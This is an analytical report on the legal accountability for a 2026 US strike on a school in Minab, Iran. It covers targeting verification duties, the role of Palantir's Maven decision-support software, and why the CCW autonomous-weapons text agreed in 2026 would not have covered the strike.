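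An officer could use the American wording to argue that the information available was the DIA's record, which described a military building. That defence is weak if better information was easy to obtain, because the duty to verify includes looking for it.

The rule on doubt requires attackers to presume that a place such as a school, home or place of worship has no military use if they are unsure whether it does. The Pentagon's manual used to deny that customary law contained this presumption, but the 2023 edition came close to adopting it.

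### How the rules apply to the school

By 2026 the building had been identifiable as a school for years from its football pitch, painted walls and website. Orenstein finds it hard to reconcile using data that was years out of date with the duty to do everything feasible, because the target was fixed and unclassified images showed the change.

Natali Gbele, a doctoral researcher in Munich, makes a similar point in Völkerrechtsblog, citing the international lawyer Marko Milanovic. Journalists identified the school from public sources alone, so the military presumably could have too. Unlike the planners, the journalists knew which building to look at. Still, the United States chose when the war would start, so checking a recent image of each fixed target beforehand seems practicable.

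The military's own rules also required current data. According to Orenstein, US targeting doctrine instructs officers to review all sources of intelligence and not simply accept a database label. A former DIA analyst said in a Sky documentary, described by Woodcock and Dorsey, that the agency required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. If that rule applied to the Minab entry, staff should have reviewed the entry at least once, and perhaps three times, after the wall went up. These internal rules are good evidence of what the military considered feasible, though they are not international law.

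The rule on doubt may have added little, because an officer who read in an official record that the building was military may have had no doubt. But if one of the re-vetting messages that CNN reported concerned this site, anyone who saw it had reason for doubt and should have treated the building as civilian until someone checked.

Another rule, proportionality, forbids attacks that planners expect to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military gain. It probably would not have stopped the strike either because, as Orenstein explains, planners who thought they were attacking an unoccupied military building would have expected few civilian deaths.

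Orenstein also asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the hits on the school. Article 57 requires attackers to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The first wave was probably too short for a reassessment, so the question is more serious for the second wave.

### A violation, a war crime or a mistake

Kumar cites a joint statement of 2 April in which more than 100 US-based international law experts said the strike had likely violated the laws of war and could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless. Orenstein had reached a similar view of the violation a week earlier. He considers an attack on a building that is in fact civilian to be, on its face, a breach of the principle of distinction, and inadequate checking to be a separate breach.

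The American allowance for good-faith mistakes complicates the first of these. If the officers' belief was reasonable, the United States would say they had complied with the law even though they hit a school. Whether the belief was reasonable depends on what they checked. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) said in March that the findings could not be "boiled down to a blameless mistake".

Rona (2026) explains in *The Iranian School Strike*, published in Opinio Juris, that a violation is not automatically a war crime. A court must also find that an individual had a criminal state of mind. Orenstein applies the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, which generally requires intent and knowledge. He thinks a prosecution would probably fail because nobody in the targeting chain seems to have known that the building was a school.

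Kumar relies on a different line of cases. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross also counts recklessness as wilful in its study of customary law. The US military, however, generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately. After US forces struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, military investigators found breaches of the law of armed conflict but no war crime, because they reserved that label for intentional acts.

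If recklessness is enough, prosecutors still have to distinguish it from negligence. A reckless officer knows there is a serious risk of hitting civilians and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent one fails to notice the risk. In the Asser Institute interview, Marta Bo says she thinks the failure to check was so plain that it would be hard to deny the people involved had at least consciously accepted the risk. This doesn't seem to follow, because people who trust a record may never think about the risk.

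The later evidence makes recklessness more plausible. The former DIA analyst said that staff routinely warned senior personnel about records that had gone years without review, and that the agency's leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. Woodcock and Dorsey write that using information known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard for civilians. But people at the DIA could have known that the database was unreliable without CENTCOM officers knowing that this entry was wrong. CNN's report that senior officers bypassed warnings would help to show that the officers knew, if the warnings covered Minab.

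In November two more lawyers, Amann and Dannenbaum, published *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026), which examined whether the evidence showed a violation. By then the UN's findings and most of the press investigations were available. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026), which they published the next day, dealt with US accountability.

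*The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that this law is poorly suited to giving the public the clarity it wants immediately after an attack. That fits the question of war crimes, which depends on what particular officers knew. It is less persuasive about the duty to verify, because the main facts about the building were public within two weeks.

### The UN mission's finding

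The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran consists of three independent experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

Under the laws of war, an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, however accurate the weapon. The mission counted seven points of detonation across the school and the base, with direct hits on the centre of the school, according to YAC News. It found that the first missile struck the lower floor and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. It concluded that the attackers had meant to hit the building, and ruled out both a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base.

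Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the school was clearly identifiable. The mission cited civil society groups that considered failures of verification the most likely explanation. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article for Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission held that the United States had acted wilfully, "with the requisite mental element of recklessness".

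The mission therefore found that the United States meant to hit the building, which is different from finding that it knew the building was a school. Anzalone's own summary, that the United States intentionally targeted "a school building", is easy to misread as saying that it knew.

The weakest step is inferring recklessness from the seriousness of the failure, because the quoted passages do not identify anyone who knew of the risk. The legal basis is also open to dispute. The Rome Statute does not list launching an indiscriminate attack as a separate crime, so the finding presumably rests on customary law. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court would need. The report is not legally binding, but its findings could eventually support a case in an international court, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes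 in Iran strikes*.

### Commanders and the defence secretary

The officer who approved the strike is the most obvious person to hold responsible, since Article 57 applies directly to people who decide on attacks. Gbele adds that commanders who rely on information from intelligence services must still assess its reliability. The main obstacle is that the material described a military facility, so prosecutors would need evidence that the commander had reason to doubt it.

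An earlier case would help the defence. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, a committee advised the tribunal's prosecutor on whether to investigate. It thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for the strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because another agency had given them the wrong information. A CENTCOM commander could argue that the DIA did the same, though less convincingly if officers had bypassed warnings.

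Commanders can also be liable for crimes by their subordinates. For military commanders, the Rome Statute requires only that they should have known of the crimes. Orenstein thinks this route is probably closed, but relies on the statute's test for civilian superiors, who must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. Even under the military test, a subordinate must have committed a crime, and everyone below the commander may have believed that the building was military.

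The stricter test would apply to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who cut the civilian-protection programme despite CENTCOM's warning. Kumar wants investigators to consider whether these cuts helped make the strike possible. She also cites commentators who argue that the duty to gather information before an attack can extend to the highest levels of command. But CENTCOM warned of a general risk, and a court would probably want evidence that Hegseth had disregarded something much more specific.

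### Targeting officers, analysts and the database

Orenstein proposes charging the officers who created the coordinates with dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for US service members. Prosecutors would have to prove that an officer had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that anyone intended to hit a school. This is the most realistic route to a conviction, although the offence sounds minor for a strike that killed so many children.

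Prosecutors would still have to connect the failure to a particular person. An officer may have followed the usual procedure, and a military lawyer who reviewed the same outdated label would not have found the error. Article 92 also covers only people in uniform, not the DIA's civilian analysts. The federal War Crimes Act applies to civilians, but it requires intent and exempts collateral damage and lawful attacks. It also gives the defence secretary a say in whether the Justice Department prosecutes.

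The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 is an unlikely defendant because the analyst recorded them. The managers of the official database had more power to correct it, and may have understood the danger better than anyone at CENTCOM. But Article 57 concerns people who plan or decide on attacks. A manager who let records become outdated in 2019 was doing neither, and could not know whether the United States would ever attack Minab.

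Managers' neglect still counts against the military as a whole. As Gbele notes, the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing said commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and assessing intelligence about targets. Managers can also be disciplined without a trial, as when the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others after the Belgrade strike.

### Palantir

Of the parties that might be responsible, Palantir is the hardest to hold liable in court. The International Criminal Court tries only individuals. Palantir's executives could in theory be accomplices to a war crime, but prosecutors would have to prove both the crime and that the executives knowingly helped someone commit it. Selling software that passes on a customer's outdated data would hardly be enough.

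The families could try to sue for damages instead, but American courts have rejected a very similar claim. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Relatives sued the US government and the companies that made parts of the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992, holding that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the US military directs force in wartime.

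It is also unclear whether the fault lay in the product or in how the military used it. Bo says that such systems can flag old data and prompt further checks, and that planners who fail to configure them properly breach their duty to take precautions. On that view, the military is responsible. But the feature Palantir added after the strike suggests that Maven's earlier checks were inadequate. If the company led officers to expect such a check, it would bear some moral responsibility, even if no court would hear the case.

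### The United States as a state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, a rule that the United States accepted when it ratified the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare. The families would not have to identify which officer or analyst made the mistake, because all of them were acting for the state. Kumar explains that if the attack was unlawful, the United States owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The UN mission also called for full compensation.

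This is the strongest legal claim, but no court is well placed to hear it. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s and later ended a treaty with Iran that had allowed some cases to go ahead. US law bars most claims for damages arising from combat or from events abroad.

The International Criminal Court could try individuals, but neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. Iran could accept its jurisdiction over the period of the strike, but this would also expose Iranian officials to investigation. In the same report, the UN mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity. The Security Council could refer the case to the court, but the United States could veto the referral.

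The most likely outcome is a payment without an admission of liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner, to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice. Such a payment would help the families in Minab but leave the legal question unanswered.

### What the US government has acknowledged

Reuters (2026) reported on 5 March that US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible for the strike. President Trump, who had blamed Iran, later said he was "willing to live with" whatever the inquiry found, according to Common Dreams. On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report.

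Hegseth announced on 13 March that a general from outside CENTCOM would lead a command investigation. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* explains that this kind of inquiry is administrative and cannot convict anyone, but investigators should refer possible war crimes to the military's criminal investigators. The article cites a study of more than 200 such inquiries, which found that the military rarely interviewed survivors or visited the site.

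Rona wrote at the end of March that the Pentagon had "conceded responsibility", but it was anonymous officials who had made the preliminary finding public. Republican senator John Kennedy gave the clearest apology, saying he was "so sorry" and calling the strike a mistake. Members of the administration have stressed that the United States would never deliberately target a school, but this does not address recklessness or a failure to verify the target.

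In June Trump said the strike was not done "on purpose" and referred questions to Hegseth, according to Amnesty International USA. That month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the investigation.

The US government rejected the UN mission's report in September. A White House spokesperson accused the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. AP reported that the administration had still not directly accepted responsibility for Minab. The administration has said only that the attack on the school "correlated" with US strikes on an IRGC base. CENTCOM denied carrying out another strike covered by the report, on a sports complex in the city of Lamerd.

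### Whether enforcing existing law would be enough

There is a good case that existing law would have been enough in Minab. The law required the military to verify the target, and checking a recent image could have revealed the school. This duty was the same whether an analyst or Maven had proposed the building. Gbele agrees that the legal threshold doesn't change when militaries use AI, though she thinks the duty to verify then extends to the reliability of the software. Orenstein says that if Maven passed on an old label, the system may have "laundered" the error by making it look more certain. He thinks a human must remain accountable when someone approves the strike.

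Woodcock and Dorsey are less confident that the old standards will hold. The legal tests are what was feasible and what a reasonable commander would do, and both depend partly on how militaries normally work. If militaries routinely approve targets at the speed of their software, checks that once seemed reasonable may come to look impractical. Accounts of Minab already hint at this, since Gbele says they attributed the missing checks to the fast pace of the war's opening phase. A court should reject speed as an excuse for a fixed site like the Minab school, but might accept it for a missile launcher that software had found ten minutes earlier.

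Software may also make individual guilt harder to prove. Criminal law usually requires proof that the accused knew about a risk. If a system combines many sources and shows an officer only a recommendation, warnings about the data may never reach the person who approves the strike. Everyone involved might then be somewhat negligent without anyone being reckless. The DIA's database could have produced this gap in individual responsibility without Maven, and the gap doesn't affect the state's responsibility.

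The law is least clear about the software itself. Gbele and Bo derive duties to assess and configure decision-support systems from Article 57, but these are scholars' interpretations, which a government could reject. Another article of the Protocol requires legal reviews of new weapons and methods of warfare, but lawyers dispute whether it covers decision-support systems. No rule limits how often such a system may be wrong or requires it to show officers the age of its data.

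Enforcement is the bigger problem for Minab, because the government accused of breaking the law also controls the evidence and any likely prosecution. A clearer rule could help future investigators by requiring militaries to record what the software recommended and who accepted it. But the Pentagon could withhold that record, as it has withheld its report on the school.

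## Whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would have covered the strike

No treaty on autonomous weapons exists yet, but in September 2026 the CCW expert group agreed on a text that could become the core of one. That text would not have covered the Minab strike, because it defines a weapon as autonomous only if it can choose its own target, and people had settled on the target before anyone launched the missile. The Pentagon's policy and the Red Cross's proposals would not have stopped the strike either, because both deal mainly with weapons rather than with the software that helps officers fill a target list.

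### The definition the experts agreed on

The expert group's report is dated 4 September. That evening the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed stopping the clock so that delegates could finish. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed the following day.

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, quotes paragraph 25's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition has four parts, and the Minab strike fits some of them.

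| Part of the definition | The Minab strike |
|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | Possibly met, if Maven and the missile count as one system |
| "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | The missile engaged the target. People did the rest, perhaps with Maven's help |
| "in a way that results in loss of life" | Met |
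| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | Not met |

Under a more specific sub-paragraph, a weapon is still autonomous if people only describe a set of possible targets, such as any tank in a certain valley, and the weapon picks from it. It is not autonomous if people have chosen the specific target or the specific group of targets. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said shortly before the group adopted the text that a group of targets had to be one that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they had identified.

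### Who selected the school

On the public evidence, officers had put the building on a target list and a commander had approved the attack before the Navy launched the missile. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation argued during the final negotiations that when personnel have determined the specific target, a human has already made the critical judgment.

The answer is less clear if Maven recommended the school. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari points out that selection has many stages. In NATO's version, staff find possible targets, build a file on each, test the intelligence, confirm that the target is lawful, and then nominate and rank it. Software can do part of this work, so in ordinary language a machine may help to select a target.

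Sari, though, thinks that selecting a target under the definition means determining the specific target. He thinks the definition excludes decision-support tools because they inform a human decision. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also concluded that an earlier draft would not cover such systems. On this reading, a list of proposed targets is not yet a selection, and an officer who accepts an entry has selected that target even if Maven proposed it.

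Campaigners could object to the word "themselves" in the chair's explanation, because an officer who accepts a recommendation unread has hardly determined anything. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it probably wouldn't bring the strike under the definition, since any human intervention seems to be enough to take a system outside it. The group kept all three verbs, although Sari had urged it to drop "identify" and treat identification as part of selection, partly because a token human contribution to one function could otherwise exclude a system from the definition.

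The word "capable" gives campaigners a better argument. In den Bosch said the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Sari notes that in a network of sensors, software and launchers, different parts may identify a target on different days, so it may be impossible to say beforehand which of them make up the weapon. If Maven could send a target straight to a launcher without anyone's approval, the whole arrangement might count as autonomous. But nobody has reported that the system used against Iran could do this with a Tomahawk.

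### What the rules on human control would have required

The adopted text requires "control and human judgment" over these weapons but omits the campaigners' word "meaningful". At a preparatory meeting the following week, In den Bosch summarised the rules, according to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Control is meant to ensure that people comply with the law of armed conflict. People must also be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

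The June draft gives a better idea of what this might involve in practice. According to Sari's account in August, it required:

- judgment and control at a level appropriate to the situation and the weapon
- a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human"
- critical functions that are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The Minab strike falls outside the definition, so these rules would not have applied to it. Even if states had extended them to targeting software, the military could have met much of the standard on paper and still hit the school. There was a chain of command, legal advisers normally review a target before a commander approves it, and an old database label is easy to explain.

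Two of the requirements might have helped. The CENTCOM staff who expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence misunderstood the software, and a rule that users must understand the system could have exposed this mistake before the war. Traceability would have let investigators establish afterwards whether Maven recommended the building and who accepted the recommendation.

Even governments that accepted the rules disagree about how much the rules add to existing law. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier word order, "human judgment and control", but said it could support the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control. It added that the paragraphs containing "must" reflect only the obligations each state already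 has. On Türkiye's reading, even a text that covered Maven would have left the US military's duty to verify unchanged.

That duty also helps explain why the experts concentrated on weapons that choose their own targets. Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information about a target, assessing how reliable that information is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that it is the object the weapon will hit. An attacker who picks a target in advance can complete all four before launch. The operator of a Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area looking for radar signals, can't complete all four before launch because the operator doesn't yet know which radar it will attack.

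The Tomahawk did not prevent the officers from doing this checking before the Minab strike, since they had a fixed address. The error was probably in the second task, assessing whether the information was reliable. A treaty written to address the problem posed by the Harpy would deal with a different kind of failure.

### The Pentagon's standard and the Red Cross's proposals

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of an autonomous weapon, one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", to the 2012 version. The current version drops "human" from the definition but still defines an operator as a person,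 as Sari (2026) notes in a longer working paper.

The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Software may suggest possible targets to the operator and rank them, as long as a person makes the decision. The Minab strike fits this description quite well. The directive would therefore have regulated the weapon but allowed the strike, because the commander had the chance to exercise judgment, even if he did so on false information.

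US officials also treat the "appropriate" level in the American standard as varying with the weapon and the situation, which makes it hard to show that a particular officer fell short. The standard is a department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without another government's consent.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict, and limit how long, where and in what situations people may use the others. In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) said any binding instrument should also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and allow the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature.

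These rules would not have covered the strike either, since they apply to weapons that select their own targets. Extending them to every guided missile would not have helped much. The ban on targeting humans would not apply because the missile's target was a building. The attack would have broken the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, since a school is not, but officers who believed the record would have thought they were complying. Limits on time and area would do little to constrain a missile that flies directly to one set of coordinates.

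The Red Cross principle that decisions about the lawfulness of an attack "cannot be delegated to machine processes" comes closer to covering the Minab strike. If states applied it to target lists, an officer could not treat Maven's recommendation as proof that a building was military. Sari objects that the principle goes too far for autonomous weapons, because checking a target involves both factual and legal judgments, and a machine has to do some of the checking after launch. His objection is much weaker for a fixed building that officers can examine in advance.

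| Standard | Result for the Minab strike | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| CCW text, September 2026 | Missed | People had chosen the specific target |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Regulated the weapon, did not forbid the strike | The commander could exercise judgment |
| Red Cross bans and limits | Missed | They cover only weapons that select targets |

The existing duty to verify a target, which probably did forbid the attack, applies whatever weapon or software a military uses.

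### Three ways to close the gap

States could widen the definition. According to SIPRI, some participants have argued that decision-support systems already belong in the Geneva talks, because the expert group's mandate covers emerging technologies "in the area of" autonomous weapons. They say these systems and autonomous weapons raise similar legal and humanitarian concerns. The final text may have moved slightly in their direction, since it uses the phrase "operating together", which is looser than the "functionally integrated" required of components in earlier drafts.

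In den Bosch said the new phrase meant the same as the old one. Sari doubts this, and gives the example of a military weather station that can send data to a missile battery, which can also fire without that data. If everything that might contribute to an attack counts as part of an autonomous weapon, governments may have to conduct weapons reviews of equipment that nobody would call a weapon.

A longer list of components would not by itself make the treaty cover the Minab strike. States would also have to change the exclusion for targets that people have chosen, perhaps by asking how much the person contributed to the choice. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn similarly recommend that lawmakers ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. But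 a Tomahawk aimed at coordinates from an old database would still rank near the bottom of a scale of autonomy.

Separate rules for decision-support systems would fit the case better. Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, and Amnesty International wants a halt. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, an academic article, takes a less drastic approach, arguing for precautions beyond the human operator at every stage of verification. A rule based on this approach could require software to display the age of a record, or to compare it with a recent image before recommending a strike, and either requirement might have made a difference at Minab.

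The objections to a treaty on decision-support systems are practical. Militaries use the same software for supply, planning and targeting, so drafters would have trouble defining what the rules cover. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance. Even in the talks on autonomous weapons, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) discusses decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons, but governments have not started negotiating a treaty on them.

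National limits are the quickest option. Russia told the September meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide its form. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions because people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress or the Pentagon could go further and set minimum checks for any target that software recommends.

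Austria objects that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law, which is a good argument against relying on national rules alone. For Minab, however, an American rule would have had one large advantage over a treaty, because it would have bound the US military whether or not Washington joined one. A defence secretary can weaken a Pentagon policy as easily as Hegseth cut the civilian-protection staff, but a law passed by Congress would be harder to undo.

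### The conference in November

The September report recommended that states at the CCW's Review Conference endorse the text and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria said that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, but it still considered the text a solid basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch also thought the text was sufficient to begin negotiations, though it did not reflect all the progress of the past three years.

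Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later more than 70 countries were ready. Before the November conference, seven countries formally proposed negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

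By the opening day, NPR had counted at least 50 countries, including France, Germany and Italy, calling for a strict timetable to agree on binding rules. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure halfway through the week. Both figures can be right because a government can support binding rules without calling for a strict timetable.

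The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Washington proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. Russia had said in September that existing law fully applied to weapons using AI and that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons could help armies comply with the law. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of these governments could block an agreement.

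*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. It is a newsletter article from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, but most states backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish in a year.

By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all the operative parts of the plan, the usual sign that they had not agreed on them. One alternative replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Another replaced "protocol", which would have meant a treaty, with "instrument or instruments".

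On Friday supporters of a treaty proposed a "framework protocol", a term few people there seemed to understand. They then proposed an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with no promise that it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both were gone from the text by 3:30.

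The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a deadline of 2028. This gives the experts two more years, but states did not settle whether the instrument will bind them. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia, although his description of the last night is mostly about Russian objections. The American position before the conference suggests that Washington was content with the outcome.

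Løvold, NPR and the AP report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) do not mention any delegation citing Minab. Someone may have raised it in the closed meetings where much of the bargaining took place. Iran, the country with the most obvious reason to raise it, has not joined the convention. Supporters of the treaty had little to gain from raising the case, because they needed American agreement and were working from a text that did not cover the strike.

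### The reactions, and the landmine precedent

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had hoped for a legally binding deal by the end of 2026. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

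Campaigners were much more critical. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", and that delay put civilians at risk. Her phrase would cover software such as Maven, which the treaty text leaves out. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, accused governments of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought the result cast doubt on the whole forum.

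The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, wanted to leave the forum. In its *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere", to an assembly that would listen to the majority. Løvold reached the same conclusion. Russia had already argued in September that discussing these weapons in another forum would be counterproductive.

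The landmine ban is the precedent for writing a treaty outside the CCW. When CCW members agreed only on limited rules for landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban themselves, and they signed the Ottawa Convention in December 1997. This showed that a large group of states could write a treaty without waiting for the major military powers. The CCW has also had successes, including a ban on blinding lasers in 1995.

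Supporters could also try the majority procedure that Stop Killer Robots had proposed before the conference, which needs 65 CCW members. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members among the states ready to negotiate, so there would be too few if two changed their minds. Russia and the United States could also attend a conference called this way, and would probably insist on consensus.

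A treaty made outside the CCW could define autonomous weapons more broadly, because governments that opposed it would have no veto, but it would not bind those governments. If such a treaty had existed in February 2026 without the United States as a party, it would have had no direct legal effect on a US strike, even if it clearly covered target lists.

Supporters can answer that the landmine ban influenced countries that never joined it. NPR notes that the United States did not ratify the ban but over time stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile. That influence has limits, since five NATO members that border Russia announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty. Targeting software would also be harder to stigmatise than landmines, because only the military and its contractors can see Maven's recommendations, whereas people can find and photograph mines.

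Some supporters are turning to a narrower goal. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, argues for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would be easier to define than rules for a whole targeting network, but it would apply even less to the Minab strike, in which the missiles were aimed at buildings that people had chosen.
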